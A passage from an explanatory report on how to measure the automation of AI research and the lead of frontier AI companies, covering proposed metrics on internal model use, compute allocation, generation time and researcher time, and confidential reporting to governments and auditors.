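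**Internal and released models.** Companies could report when they first use each model internally, its scores at that time, and its release date. If the leading company's delay between internal use and release grew, lags measured from public models would understate its lead. Outsiders would also need to know whether the company was using the unreleased model for research.

One of the 14 metrics would help to show whether AI is doing more of the research. Companies would report how they divide their computing power between training, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. If internal use grew faster than customer use, AI would probably be doing more of the research, whereas equal growth might only mean that the company was expanding. A drop in customer demand could also raise internal use relative to customer use, so this metric needs to be compared with revenue. In 2024,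 many frontier companies stopped disclosing even the computing power used for their main training runs.

Growing computing power probably inflated past estimates of r, the returns to research effort. To improve on those estimates, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much they spend on people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a simpler measure, computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. Counting only computing and salaries, that share was 59% in OpenAI's 2024 budget ($1 billion of $1.7 billion). If the company doubled its computing budget for experiments without automating anything, the share would rise to 74%. A higher share could therefore reflect either automation or more spending on experiments. A company could get better evidence by comparing teams that have the same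 computing budget for experiments but use different amounts of AI labour.

**Generation time.** None of the 14 metrics measures how long one round of AI development takes, though Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much training runs and other slow processes hold back progress. A company four months behind the leader is just over one round behind if rounds take three months, but almost nine behind if they take two weeks. To measure generation time, outsiders need to know when each model was ready to help build the next. They can't rely on release dates, because a company may release several versions of one model or finish several rounds without releasing anything.

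**Economic feedback.** Sytsma recommends watching for a change from shrinking gaps to growing ones, instead of waiting for a particular level of capability. He suggests tracking how quickly AI use expands, how much money goes into hardware and how much developers learn from customers' use. Investors and chip suppliers can see some of the spending, but usually only the developers know whether customers' data improves the next model.

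### The last human task

Software could also record how AI researchers divide their time, for example between writing code and checking what AI has written. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would count a large shift towards directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. Headcount is harder to interpret. A fall might mean that AI had replaced researchers. But researchers can become more valuable while they do the last tasks that AI can't, so a company might hire more of them until shortly before full automation.

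Most of these figures arrive late, and an important change may look small. Going from 98% to 99% automation halves the work left to people, which doubles the possible speed-up. Automating the last remaining tasks could end the gradual phase while barely changing the percentage automated. Companies should therefore also report which tasks still need people and how long those tasks take.

### Reporting the lead

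Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies start collecting the easier metrics, and that independent researchers estimate what they can from public sources. Job profiles give some idea of headcount, and spending gives a rough idea of how companies use their computing power. For sensitive data, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

Industry totals would help to detect an acceleration, but they would not show which companies were benefiting from it. If AI leads 60% of research at each of three equally large companies, the average is 60%. The average is also 60% if AI leads all of the research at one company and 40% at each of the other two, which is far more dangerous for competition. At least one trusted body therefore needs figures for each company, based on the same definitions and dates.

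Chan and colleagues observe that existing reporting laws either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose standard reports to governments and auditors, and suggest that governments consider requiring independent tests before a company uses a new system internally. Those tests would also give outsiders a dated record of internal capability, which forecasters now lack.

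Companies' own figures need checking, because a company might understate automation to avoid regulation or overstate it to impress investors. Evaluators with access to several companies could compare their internal models and publish only how far the leading company is ahead of the second, not their names or methods. Publishing even that could do harm, because rival governments might be frightened by a long lead, and the leader might decide that slowing down was too risky if its lead was short.
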